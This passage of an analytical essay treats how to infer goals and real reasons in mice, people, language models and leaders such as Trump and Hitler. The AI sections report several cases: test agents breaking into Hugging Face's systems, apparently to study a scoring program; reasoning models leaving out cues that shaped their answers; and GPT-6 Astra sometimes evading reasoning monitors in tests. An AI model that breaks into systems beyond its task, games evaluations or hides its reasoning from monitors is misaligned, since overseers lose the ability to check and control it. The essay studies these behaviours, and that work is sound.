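In the first case, there is no cheese in the grid. In the second, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. Anything the mouse or the stone does in these cases is equally good for reaching the supposed goal, so Rajcic and Søgaard worry that a measure will count random behaviour as perfect pursuit of it.

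MEG can handle these cases because it is zero whenever a system's choices make no difference to the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone and, depending on how researchers set up the problem, the black hole. They object that when there is no cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But this seems right, because we can't learn whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it in a grid without any. The zero would be misleading only if we took it as proof that the mouse doesn't want cheese.

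Rajcic and Søgaard think Everitt and colleagues' approach could also help, because it takes account of how little the stone can do. But the best result the stone can achieve is the same as its random result, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

Identifying the exact goal is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters can tell these apart by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, much as psychologists spoiled the food that rats had worked for. The measures can therefore help researchers decide between any two goals that lead to different behaviour in some test, but they can't show that only one goal is correct, because somebody can always describe a more specific goal that fits all the tests so far.

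There is no practical way to apply the measures to the last example, in which two mice compete for the same cheese. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or she may be bluffing. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other is likely to do, which depends on what the other expects her to do. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits the measures, because political leaders and AI agents in groups usually have to anticipate others who are also anticipating them.

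Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help show whether it has a goal. They criticise a study by Xu and Rivera (2024), *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Xu and Rivera trained some copies of a language model to predict every token in a text and others to predict only one token chosen at random. They reasoned that systems with rarer rewards have to look further ahead. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their internal activity, and it still could when the copies had trained on different maths problems. This shows only that the classifier can recognise a kind of training, which may or may not give a model goals.

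Rajcic and Søgaard's own experiment is also inconclusive. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its weights. They infer that networks can pursue the same goal in so many different ways that a probe can't detect it. However, two networks can do exactly the same thing with their units in a different order, which makes raw weights very hard to compare. Probes that read a network's activity while it runs have done much better, including the one that roughly located GPT-OSS-20B's goal.

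Rajcic and Søgaard don't think researchers should abandon these measures, but they want researchers to state their assumptions and also watch how systems behave in realistic simulations. They are right that a system's score for goal-directedness depends on the goal, the alternatives it is compared with, and the situations. But once researchers have settled these, they can't choose the result, so anyone who measures the mouse that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time will get 0.28 bits.

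### When the beliefs are unknown too

In the simplest example, MacDermott and colleagues' mouse can see where the cheese is, so we can infer what it wants from where it goes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind explain why this is harder with language models. They describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us work out the third. If a dog wants food and believes that nobody is guarding it, we can guess that the dog will take it.

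Many combinations of belief and desire can explain the same action. A mouse that turns left may want cheese and believe that it is on the left, or may want to avoid cheese and believe that it is on the right. Even after watching the mouse turn left a hundred times, we can't tell which explanation is right if we know nothing about its beliefs. We can usually assume that animals want to eat, escape danger, fight or mate, and then infer what they believe. Smith and colleagues point out that we don't know which basic desires, if any, to attribute to a language model, and that its beliefs can change with the wording of a prompt.

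In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro is told to play a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. When the President asks about it, the model assures him that every document is safe. If the model believed the situation was real and wanted to mislead him, it lied. But its answer also describes the agent's rigid posture and the adrenaline in his veins, like a passage from a thriller. If the model took the prompt for a writing exercise and wanted to do it well, it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

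Another prompt contained a question about viruses, a warning that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, gave a wrong answer, which looks like deception. But it often then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which would be odd if it meant to deceive the user. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model was trying both to refuse and to follow the one-letter instruction.

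They also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the instruction probably changed what the model believed about itself, though it could have been lying persistently. By contrast, when they told models playing characters like the secret agent to stop role-playing, the models almost always gave their real identity.

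Researchers can get around this problem by changing one part of the triad while keeping another fixed. A dog might whine at the door as though it needs the toilet, then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it goes on whining in the same way, it has probably just learned that whining works. Researchers can run similar tests on an AI agent by giving it false information and then correcting that information, or by changing only its instructions.

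Even this may not settle exactly what a system believes. If you tell a colleague that you left your keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether you believed it was on the bed or in a coat pocket.

### Motives in a single episode

When an AI system does something alarming, people want to know why before anyone has run such tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in their animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing for. It warns that research on scheming could repeat these mistakes.

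In a famous anecdote from that period, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some signs, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or just pointed out some water and a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised this doubt after he studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's apparent sentences copied his teachers' signs. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how often Washoe produced combinations that made no sense, and what she signed when she saw a swan on dry land.

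In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concludes that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

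The break-in alone can't show this, because agents that wanted the answers and believed Hugging Face had them would also have broken in. What the agents looked for once inside is better evidence, but they might have studied the scoring program first because they believed it would lead them to the answers. Understanding the program might also have been a means to a high score, in which case METR's conclusion would be about the agents' immediate goal, not their final one. It also matters whether the agents believed they were attacking a real company or thought the target was part of the exercise.

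We have more evidence about the agents' motives than about Washoe's, because the agents exchanged written messages. But a reader can probably find a few messages in a large collection to support almost any motive. To heed Summerfield and colleagues' warning about anecdotes, researchers could decide in advance what would count as evidence for each motive, then count all the messages that fit each one and those that fit neither. The count might also show that different agents had different motives.

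A better test would be to repeat the exercise in a sealed copy of the environment and give some of the agents a full description of the scoring program at the start. If the agents broke in only to understand the program, those given the description should no longer do so. If they break in anyway and go straight for the answers, METR's explanation is probably wrong, at least for those agents. However, the description might also make them suspect that somebody is watching for cheating, and they could behave better for that reason alone.

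## Whether stated reasons are the real reasons

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left written messages about what they were doing, which a rat in an experiment cannot do. A speaker's explanation can be valuable evidence, but only if it tells us something we couldn't have guessed from watching the behaviour. Explanations from both AI systems and people often fail this test. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone gives a sincere but false account of why they acted.

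### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

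In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning the pair "ocean" and "moon", for instance, was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when they had to name a detergent. Cues like this raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20% on average. When students explained their answers, hardly any mentioned the memorised words. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

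Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked why they did something, they answer by working out what would plausibly lead someone to do it. Their best evidence is that people who had only read a description of an experiment made predictions very similar to the explanations that participants gave. If a stranger can give the same explanation, hearing it from the person who acted adds very little evidence about the real reason.

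The experiments have weaknesses, and Nisbett and Wilson admit several of them. Some shoppers may have realised that position had influenced them but been too embarrassed to say so. An influence may also have been only one of several causes. Since 10% of students gave the expected word without any cue, about half of those who gave it after a cue would probably have done so anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" could have been a true explanation. The researchers also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they predicted what would matter no better than their participants did.

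*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about introspection confuse a mental process with its cause. Suppose a shopper inspects the stockings from left to right, and the last pair feels softest because she is paying more attention by then. If she picks it because it feels softest, she is right about her reason, even though the pair's position explains why it felt that way. This objection works only if the pair felt softer before she chose it. If softness first occurred to her when the interviewer asked, she confabulated. We can't tell from the survey which happened.

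### Defending the wrong photograph

The stocking survey shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals who give mistaken reasons for their choices. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). The figure rose to no more than 26% when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion.

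People defended the swapped photographs as confidently and in as much detail as the ones they had chosen. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair, which can't have been the reason. But other people praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding, so they must have been giving a true reason for their original choice.

*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes that other researchers have replicated the basic effect with consumer goods, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. But these experiments generally count a swap as unnoticed if the participant doesn't mention it, and people may notice a swap without mentioning it.

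*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between photographs on a computer. The researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Once the researchers had explained the trick, participants picked out 84% of the swaps from a sheet showing all the pairs, and wrongly named fewer than one other pair each on average. Ten people had never objected, yet they recognised nearly seven of their eight swaps, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at others, even when they said nothing.

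Grassi and colleagues' results suggest that some apparent confabulation is just people playing along. Eight of the ten participants who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. They knew which picture they had chosen, but anyone listening would still have got the wrong reason. The results don't show how many people silently noticed the card trick in 2005, because Grassi and colleagues' participants saw more swaps, had five seconds to look at each picture before they spoke, and had no conjuror to mislead them.

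### Why people can still act for reasons

The survey is a poor guide to how people usually decide, because the four pairs of stockings were identical and nobody had a reason to prefer one. Each shopper still had a reason for pointing at a pair, which was that the interviewer had asked which was best. If the interviewer had asked for the time, the shopper would have looked at her watch. But she couldn't explain why she pointed at that pair and not another.

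A stated reason is a real one when changing the consideration the speaker cites changes what she does. Suppose a commuter says she catches the 8.10 train because she has a meeting at nine. If that is a real reason, she will catch a later train when she learns that the meeting has moved to the afternoon. This test fits Davidson's view that reasons are causes, and applying it doesn't require trusting her introspection. If she still caught the 8.10, that wouldn't prove the meeting hadn't been a real reason, because she might also have wanted to sit with a friend.

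Nisbett and Wilson accept that people explain themselves accurately when an influence is noticeable and plausible, as the meeting is. They could add that anyone who knew about the meeting would have guessed her reason. But suppose she takes the slower of two trains and says it is because the fast one passes the hospital where her father died. Few observers would guess that, but once she has said it, they can check whether she switches to the fast train when engineers divert it onto another line. An explanation is often most useful as a suggestion about what to change.

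### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls such reasoning faithful to the extent that the written steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they usually look in the model's behaviour for signs of a mismatch.

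One way to test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put cues into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is D. When a cue changed the answer of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, it described the cue's influence 59% of the time. A DeepSeek model without that training did so only 7% of the time. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 and also found that reasoning models often used hints without mentioning them.

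We can estimate how much an explanation like this is worth. Suppose that a cue changes the answer to a fifth of all questions, and that a model never claims to have followed a cue that had no effect. If DeepSeek-R1 doesn't mention the cue, the chance that the cue changed its answer falls from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.41) / (0.2 × 0.41 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

For the other model, it falls only to 19%. So R1's reasoning is worth reading, though a cue it doesn't mention may still have influenced the answer. When the other model doesn't mention a cue, that is almost no evidence that the cue had no influence.

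A model may also be more likely to leave out some kinds of hints than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logical puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model seems to be hiding the help it received, but if it would have solved a puzzle without the helpful hint, it didn't leave out anything that changed its answer.

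Researchers can find unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the opposite when someone reverses the question, so that it answers "yes" both times. Its arguments probably don't decide its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for such inconsistencies in standard test questions. It finds that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, but not entirely.

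Researchers who study AI models have a big advantage over Nisbett and Wilson, because they can remove a cue and run the same model on the same question again. A shopper asked to choose stockings a second time would remember her first choice. Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning by cutting it short, rewording it or adding mistakes. If a mistake added to one step changes the answer, the model was relying on that step. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the step, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing that down.

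Models can also explain an answer afterwards, as the shoppers did. Lindsey and colleagues, who found the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also studied how that model adds two numbers. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory rather well, because the school method is what most people would guess if asked how somebody adds.

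The finding is about how the model calculates, though, not why it acts. People generally know why they are waving to a friend in a crowd, even if they can't say how they recognised the friend's face.

### What a model is able to report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's internal activity that it can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activity tends to make the model produce that word, immediately or later. They then edited these patterns, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and observed what changed.

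In one test, the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" was active, although the word appeared nowhere in the text, and the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. If the model explained that it had answered 8 because spiders have eight legs, the experiment would be good evidence that the explanation was true.

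Other behaviour doesn't depend on these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then reported that the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

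So the model could correctly explain that it was writing Spanish because the passage was in Spanish, even though its explanation came from a different state than the one that kept it writing Spanish. Nisbett and Wilson similarly claim that people who explain their behaviour correctly have applied a sound general theory to themselves and haven't observed the cause.

Gurnee and colleagues' method mainly detects concepts that a single token can express, and the patterns it finds never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. So a consideration that doesn't show up among those patterns may still have influenced what the model did.

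The same research also suggests that written reasoning sometimes helps a model reach its answer. When the researchers suppressed the strongest of these patterns, the model lost much less of its ability to solve school maths problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because writing the steps down meant the model didn't have to hold them internally.

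### Astra's reasoning becomes less revealing

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to escape detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card, which calls the change "a substantial decrease".

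These results make Astra's written reasoning weaker evidence of its motives. We can usually learn more about a minister's motives from her diary than from her press releases, and the more control a model has over its written reasoning, the more that reasoning resembles a press release. The results don't show that Astra behaves worse than Sol. OpenAI found that it was less likely to violate safety and security restrictions, and the worrying results come largely from tests in which researchers told it to evade the monitors.

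OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides a second line of reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This seems plausible given the maths result, because a model that has to write its steps down can't easily leave them out. But as models learn to do harder tasks without writing the steps down, this check will cover less of their behaviour.

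Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation between one written word and the next. Some safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

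A model like that could still have reasons, and researchers could test for them by changing its instructions or circumstances, but they would have fewer clues about what to change. OpenAI says its results show the importance of auditing methods that don't rely on reading a model's reasoning, and Gurnee and colleagues' method is one candidate.

### Reasons that come afterwards

Suppose a manager hires a friend's son. When a colleague asks why, she says that the team needed somebody who speaks Portuguese, though she hadn't thought of that until then. Her explanation is false. A month later, she turns down another friend's daughter in favour of a stranger, which she wouldn't have done if the stranger didn't speak Portuguese. The excuse has become one of her reasons, though it still doesn't explain why she hired the first man. Like one of Bratman's plans, it now rules out options she would otherwise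 have taken.

Something similar may happen in choice-blindness experiments. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people in earlier studies came to like a rejected option more after an experimenter presented it as their own choice. Perhaps defending the option persuaded them, though merely believing they had chosen it might have been enough.

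A language model's explanation of a choice can affect what the model does later in the same conversation, because its earlier words are part of its input. Suppose an AI agent picks a supplier and then writes that it did so because the firm is local. Researchers could edit the transcript, as they could a written plan, and change "local" to "cheap" before the agent has to pick another supplier. If the agent then looks for a cheap one, the reason in the transcript is guiding it, whether or not "local" explains the first choice.

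Training can make such an effect last beyond one conversation. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They didn't directly train it to behave better, but its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. When they removed the internal patterns the training had created, most of the improvement disappeared. So what a model would say about its conduct if asked can change how it behaves.

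Developers chose these principles for the model, but parents choose a child's first principles too, and the child can still come to act on them. A bigger difference might be in how people and models treat a principle after they acquire it. If the manager's firm closes its Lisbon office, she can see that Portuguese no longer matters and stop asking for it. Researchers could test whether a model's principle is a commitment in Bratman's sense by giving the model some tasks that the principle makes harder and others in which the principle plainly has no point.

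## Whether improvising leaders have plans

Researchers can rerun a language model's decision with one thing changed, but nobody can do that with a president's. The best substitute is often a long public record. Donald Trump has been giving opinions on foreign policy since 1980, decades before he could test his lines at rallies, so we can compare what he said then with what he has done in office.

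O'Neil thinks Trump learns from whichever audience he has, so his views should have changed when his audiences did. Burton says Trump's criteria of success fluctuate, in which case he shouldn't have a lasting agenda at all. A year before Trump took office, the foreign-policy scholar Thomas Wright (2016) argued instead in Politico that Trump had held a coherent worldview for three decades and was unlikely to change it much as president. In Wright's account, Trump resents America's military alliances, thinks the global economy puts the country at a disadvantage, and sympathises with authoritarian strongmen.

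### Older than the rallies

In September 1987, Trump paid $94,801 to publish an open letter as a full-page advertisement in three newspapers. The US Navy was protecting ships from Iranian attacks in the Persian Gulf, and he complained that America was doing this for allies who wouldn't help. He wanted Japan, Saudi Arabia and others to pay.

The historian Brendan Simms discusses the letter in *What drives Trump 2.0?* (Engelsberg Ideas, March 2026), which reviews what has persisted in Trump's foreign policy and what is new. He and Charlie Laderman earlier traced how Trump formed his views before taking office. The table compares Trump's statements with his later actions on six issues, mostly using Simms's evidence.

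| Issue | Earlier statement | Later action | Which account expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments by allies | 1987: allies should pay for American protection | Pressed NATO members to spend more in both terms | Wright's |
| Tariffs | 1980s: threatened tariffs on West German cars | Imposed tariffs on China in his first term, and on China and many allies in 2025 | Wright's |
| Iran | 1988: he would be harsh and take Kharg Island | Bombed nuclear sites in 2025, went to war in 2026, struck Kharg | Lasting views explain the hostility, but neither account predicted a war |
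| Canada | 1987: a very good ally | Suggested that it become the 51st state | Neither |
| Greenland | None that Simms could find before 2019 | Suggested buying it in 2019, threatened force in 2026, then signed a deal on bases | Neither |
| North Korea | 1999 and 2000: negotiate, then strike if talks fail | Made threats in 2017, then held talks, and didn't strike | Lasting views explain the concern, but not the outcome |

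The first two rows are strong evidence against Burton's view. Trump's main target changed from Japan to China, but he has made much the same complaint for nearly forty years. Wright deserves extra credit because he made his prediction before Trump had any power to act on these views.

Another part of Wright's prediction, that Trump wanted to free America from its international commitments, has proved less accurate. Simms points out that in his first term Trump sent anti-tank missiles to Ukraine and more troops to Poland and the Baltic states, and in his second he attacked Iran twice and had special forces seize Venezuela's president. Simms thinks Trump wants to charge for American protection rather than withdraw it.

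Nobody seems to have expected the claims on Canada and Greenland. Wright describes Trump as angrier with America's friends than with its enemies, which would make a quarrel with Canada about trade or defence unsurprising, but not a proposal to absorb the country. The change is consistent with O'Neil's model, but so is almost any change. It would support the model only if the model had predicted which new audience would lead Trump to want Greenland.

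The journalists Peter Baker and Susan Glasser report in their 2022 book *The Divider* that Ronald Lauder, a cosmetics heir and old friend of Trump's, gave him the idea of acquiring Greenland, although Trump told them it was his own. If they are right, the idea did not originate in a lasting worldview or a crowd's reaction, though either might explain why Trump kept it.

### Could a learner be this consistent?

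O'Neil could accept the first two rows. If complaints about freeloading allies have been popular since the 1980s, a system that repeats what works would still be making them. To tell whether Trump is such a system, we need cases in which the popular message differs from his usual one.

*Whither the "City Upon a Hill"?* offers some evidence that Trump doesn't simply repeat what pleases people. Presidents since the Second World War have regularly told Americans that their country is exceptional and has a moral mission in the world. In a 2010 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans agreed that their country's history and Constitution set it apart as the greatest in the world, so a politician who only wanted applause should have found this theme quickly. Yet in his first year as president, Trump used it less than half as often as the average postwar president. This evidence isn't decisive, because his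 own supporters may prefer to hear that foreigners are cheating them.

O'Neil's model fits Trump's domestic policy better. In an October 1999 interview, Trump gave his apparent popularity in the Reform Party as one of his reasons for joining it (Factba.se, *Tim Russert of NBC News Interviews Donald Trump on Meet the Press*, 1999). In the book he published while considering a run as that party's candidate, he proposed a one-off tax of 14.25% on fortunes of more than $10 million, supported a ban on assault weapons and took Canadian-style public health insurance seriously (The Daily Dot, *Donald Trump's 15-year-old book on public policy*, 2015). He campaigned for none of these when he sought the Republican nomination in 2016, though his position on immigration had hardly changed.

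Trump probably has lasting views on some subjects but not on others. He seems to have kept his views on trade and allies through several changes of party and audience, while his views on taxes and health care moved towards those of the voters he needed. An observer who studied only one of these pairs of subjects would get a misleading picture of him.

### North Korea before 2017

Trump had talked about North Korea's nuclear programme before 2017, though Simms writes that there is no record of it. The Daily Dot reports that in the 2000 book Trump said he was ready to bomb a North Korean reactor and would order a "surgical strike" if negotiations failed. He had said much the same on television a few months earlier. Lucey's *Trump tough talk on North Korea seen in 1999 TV interview* reports that he promised to "negotiate like crazy" first but thought it better to act before North Korea had warheads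 pointing at American cities. Fortune's *Donald Trump says he'd be willing to meet North Korea's Kim* (2016) reports that during the 2016 campaign he also said he would be willing to meet Kim Jong Un and would press China to help.

The mistake matters because it makes North Korea look like an issue Trump took up only as president. It should also make us careful about Greenland. Simms says that if Trump thought of annexing the island in the 1980s, he kept it to himself, but an old interview could still turn up and contradict him.

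However, talking about a problem in 1999 doesn't mean Trump had a plan for it. In his book, he said that negotiating would be fruitless once North Korea could hit Chicago with a nuclear missile. In November 2017, North Korea tested a missile that could probably reach Chicago, and seven months later Trump met Kim in Singapore to negotiate. When their second summit ended without a deal, he didn't order the strike that he had once said should follow failed talks.

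He could have had good reasons for this, because attacking a country that has nuclear weapons is far more dangerous than attacking one that is still trying to build them. Bratman would expect a sensible planner to reconsider in these circumstances. But if he did reconsider, the statements from 1999 and 2000 are evidence of a lasting worry rather than a lasting intention.

Trump may also have kept one belief from the 1999 interview. He said of the North Koreans, "If they think you're serious, they'll negotiate and it will never come to that." In 2017 he threatened them with "fire and fury", and talks followed the next year.

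### An old threat to Kharg Island

The most striking match between Trump's old statements and his recent conduct concerns Kharg Island, from which Iran exports about 90% of its crude oil. Middle East Eye's *Trump reportedly wants to seize Iran's Kharg Island* quotes a 1988 Guardian interview in which he said that if Iran fired one bullet at an American soldier or ship, he would "go in and take" the island.

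We should be cautious about matches like this. Anyone who has talked to reporters for forty years has said many things, and once a war begins, journalists have more reason to look for remarks that seem to predict it than for remarks that point the other way. This match is more impressive than most because the remark names a particular small island, but the Guardian interview also stated a condition, and we can check what Trump did when events met it.

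The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026). In March Trump said he would most like to take Iran's oil, as Mediaite's *Trump Wants to 'Take the Oil' From Iran* reports. By mid-July, American forces had struck Kharg two or three times but hadn't taken it.

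On 14 July, Trump reposted his words from 1988, and Trey Yingst of Fox News asked him whether he still intended to take the island. Trump's answer, which appears in Senate Democrats' *Trey Yingst Interviews President Trump at the White House* (2026), was noncommittal. He said one or two thousand troops on such a small island would be in serious danger if a single missile got through, and that he might take it once Iran had no weapons left. He also said he had ordered the military to spare the oil because the world economy needed it.

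This looks much more like looking ahead and choosing than following a fixed rule. Leslie describes a Trump who hits back whenever someone attacks him, and one bullet would have been enough to make that man retaliate. If Trump's stated reason is the real one, the number of missiles Iran has left should affect his decision, and later events may show whether it does. The interview also shows the difference between a desire and an intention. Trump had apparently liked the idea of taking Kharg for 38 years, but in July he still hadn't decided to do it.

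The repost makes later evidence harder to use, because a leader who is looking through his old interviews can deliberately act consistently with them, or repost only the ones that make him look consistent.

Another remark in the interview attracted less attention but may be better evidence of a lasting goal. Trump said he had been going to charge a fee for keeping the Strait of Hormuz open, but had dropped the idea because the countries concerned would invest in the United States instead, and because other powers might start charging fees too. In 1987 he had paid for an advertisement demanding that other countries pay for American protection of shipping in the same region. He changed his mind about the means, as Roosevelt said a leader should, but kept the goal of getting other countries to pay.

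### When a reversal could be a tactic

Trump's defenders often say his reversals are bargaining tactics. On this view, he demands more than he wants, threatens something drastic and then settles, so the apparent change of mind was planned from the start. His 1999 remark about North Korea shows he held something like this theory of threats long before he was president.

Greenland seems to fit the pattern. In January 2026, Trump threatened to take the island by force and announced extra tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. Outlook India's *Denmark Rejects Trump's Claim US Has Secured Greenland, Says Island Remains Danish* reports that the agreement he signed in September leaves Greenland under Danish sovereignty but allows two more American bases there and restricts investment from countries that might be a security threat. People who think he was bargaining will say he demanded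 the island to get the bases, while those who think he wanted to own it will say he failed.

The agreement can't settle this, since we would expect it in either case. In November, Trump told reporters that "we got Greenland", and a Danish official replied that he hadn't, according to Hindustan Times' *'Trump hasn't got Greenland'*. Trump's claim doesn't help much either, because he had a motive to call any result a victory. It would be more useful to know whether Denmark would have allowed the bases without threats. If so, the threats would be harder to explain as a way to get them.

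The reversals over Iran have been quicker:

- **June 2026.** Trump announced that a deal with Iran was complete and lifted a naval blockade, as CBS News' *Trump says U.S. deal with Iran "is now complete* (2026) reports.
- **July.** He reimposed the blockade, accused Iran of breaking a deal, and threatened to destroy its power plants and bridges within weeks.
- **December.** He said that the United States no longer needed an agreement. The blockade was still in place.

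A bargainer might lift a blockade to reward a concession, bring it back to punish a breach, and claim not to need a deal in order to get a better one. But if threats, concessions and indifference all count as tactics, the theory that he is bargaining would fit even a man with no plan. The secret strategies that Leslie and Masnick complained about have the same fault.

We can't just ask Trump which of his demands are serious, because a bargainer has good reason not to say. Lindberg and Teague, in *The Age of Trump*, are broadly sympathetic to his foreign policy, but they admit they can't tell his core convictions from his negotiating points. They add that each faction of his supporters sees its own views in what he does.

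Defenders of the theory therefore need to write down predictions before the outcome. When Trump makes a threat, they should state what he would settle for and what would make him withdraw it. The most obvious prediction is that he will withdraw it after the other side makes a substantial concession, and not before.

In 2025 the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong suggested a rival explanation, that Trump backs down whenever his tariffs frighten the markets. He summed it up as "Trump always chickens out". That April, Trump paused most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, as share and bond prices fell. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said this had been the strategy all along, but Trump himself said people had been getting "yippy".

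A list of every threat Trump makes over the next two years could help test whether he is bargaining or Armstrong is right. The useful cases would be threats that win a concession while the markets are calm, and threats that cause a market panic but win no concession. If he is bargaining, we would expect him to withdraw the first kind and keep up the second. If Armstrong is right, we would expect him to give up the second kind even though he has gained nothing. Threats followed by both a concession and a panic would be of little use.

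A defender could reply that a good bargainer also drops a threat that has become too damaging. That's true, but then the prediction has to include, in advance, how large a fall in the markets would be too damaging. Otherwise the defender can always say afterwards that the limit was wherever Trump happened to stop.

### Hitler as opportunist and as planner

Historians had a similar argument about Hitler's foreign policy, and they had far better documents to work from. Their methods are worth knowing, but the comparison is not a claim about how similar the leaders are.

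In March 1938, Austria's chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, suddenly called a referendum on his country's independence. Hitler had no invasion ready, so his generals had to improvise one in a couple of days. He seems to have decided to annex Austria completely only after crowds had welcomed him in Linz. In *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), A. J. P. Taylor argued that most of Hitler's successes came about this way. In Taylor's view, Hitler, like earlier German statesmen, wanted to make Germany the strongest power in Europe, but he had no timetable and waited for others to give him opportunities.

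Taylor had to explain away a meeting in November 1937 at which Hitler told his commanders that Germany must seize living space by 1943–45 at the latest. He thought Hitler was mostly trying to win domestic support for rearmament. He also pointed out that the opportunities Hitler described, such as a civil war in France, never arose.

Hugh Trevor-Roper attacked the book in the magazine *Encounter* that summer. He argued that Hitler had stated his central aim of conquering land in the east in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s, had kept returning to it, and had finally tried to carry it out by invading the Soviet Union in 1941. Trevor-Roper thought Taylor had dismissed the evidence that didn't suit him.

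The two sides conflicted less than they seemed to, because Taylor's best evidence was about timing and methods and Trevor-Roper's was about aims. Alan Bullock, whose 1952 biography had emphasised Hitler's opportunism, argued in a 1967 lecture that Hitler had combined consistent aims with complete opportunism about how to achieve them. Many historians came to accept some version of this.

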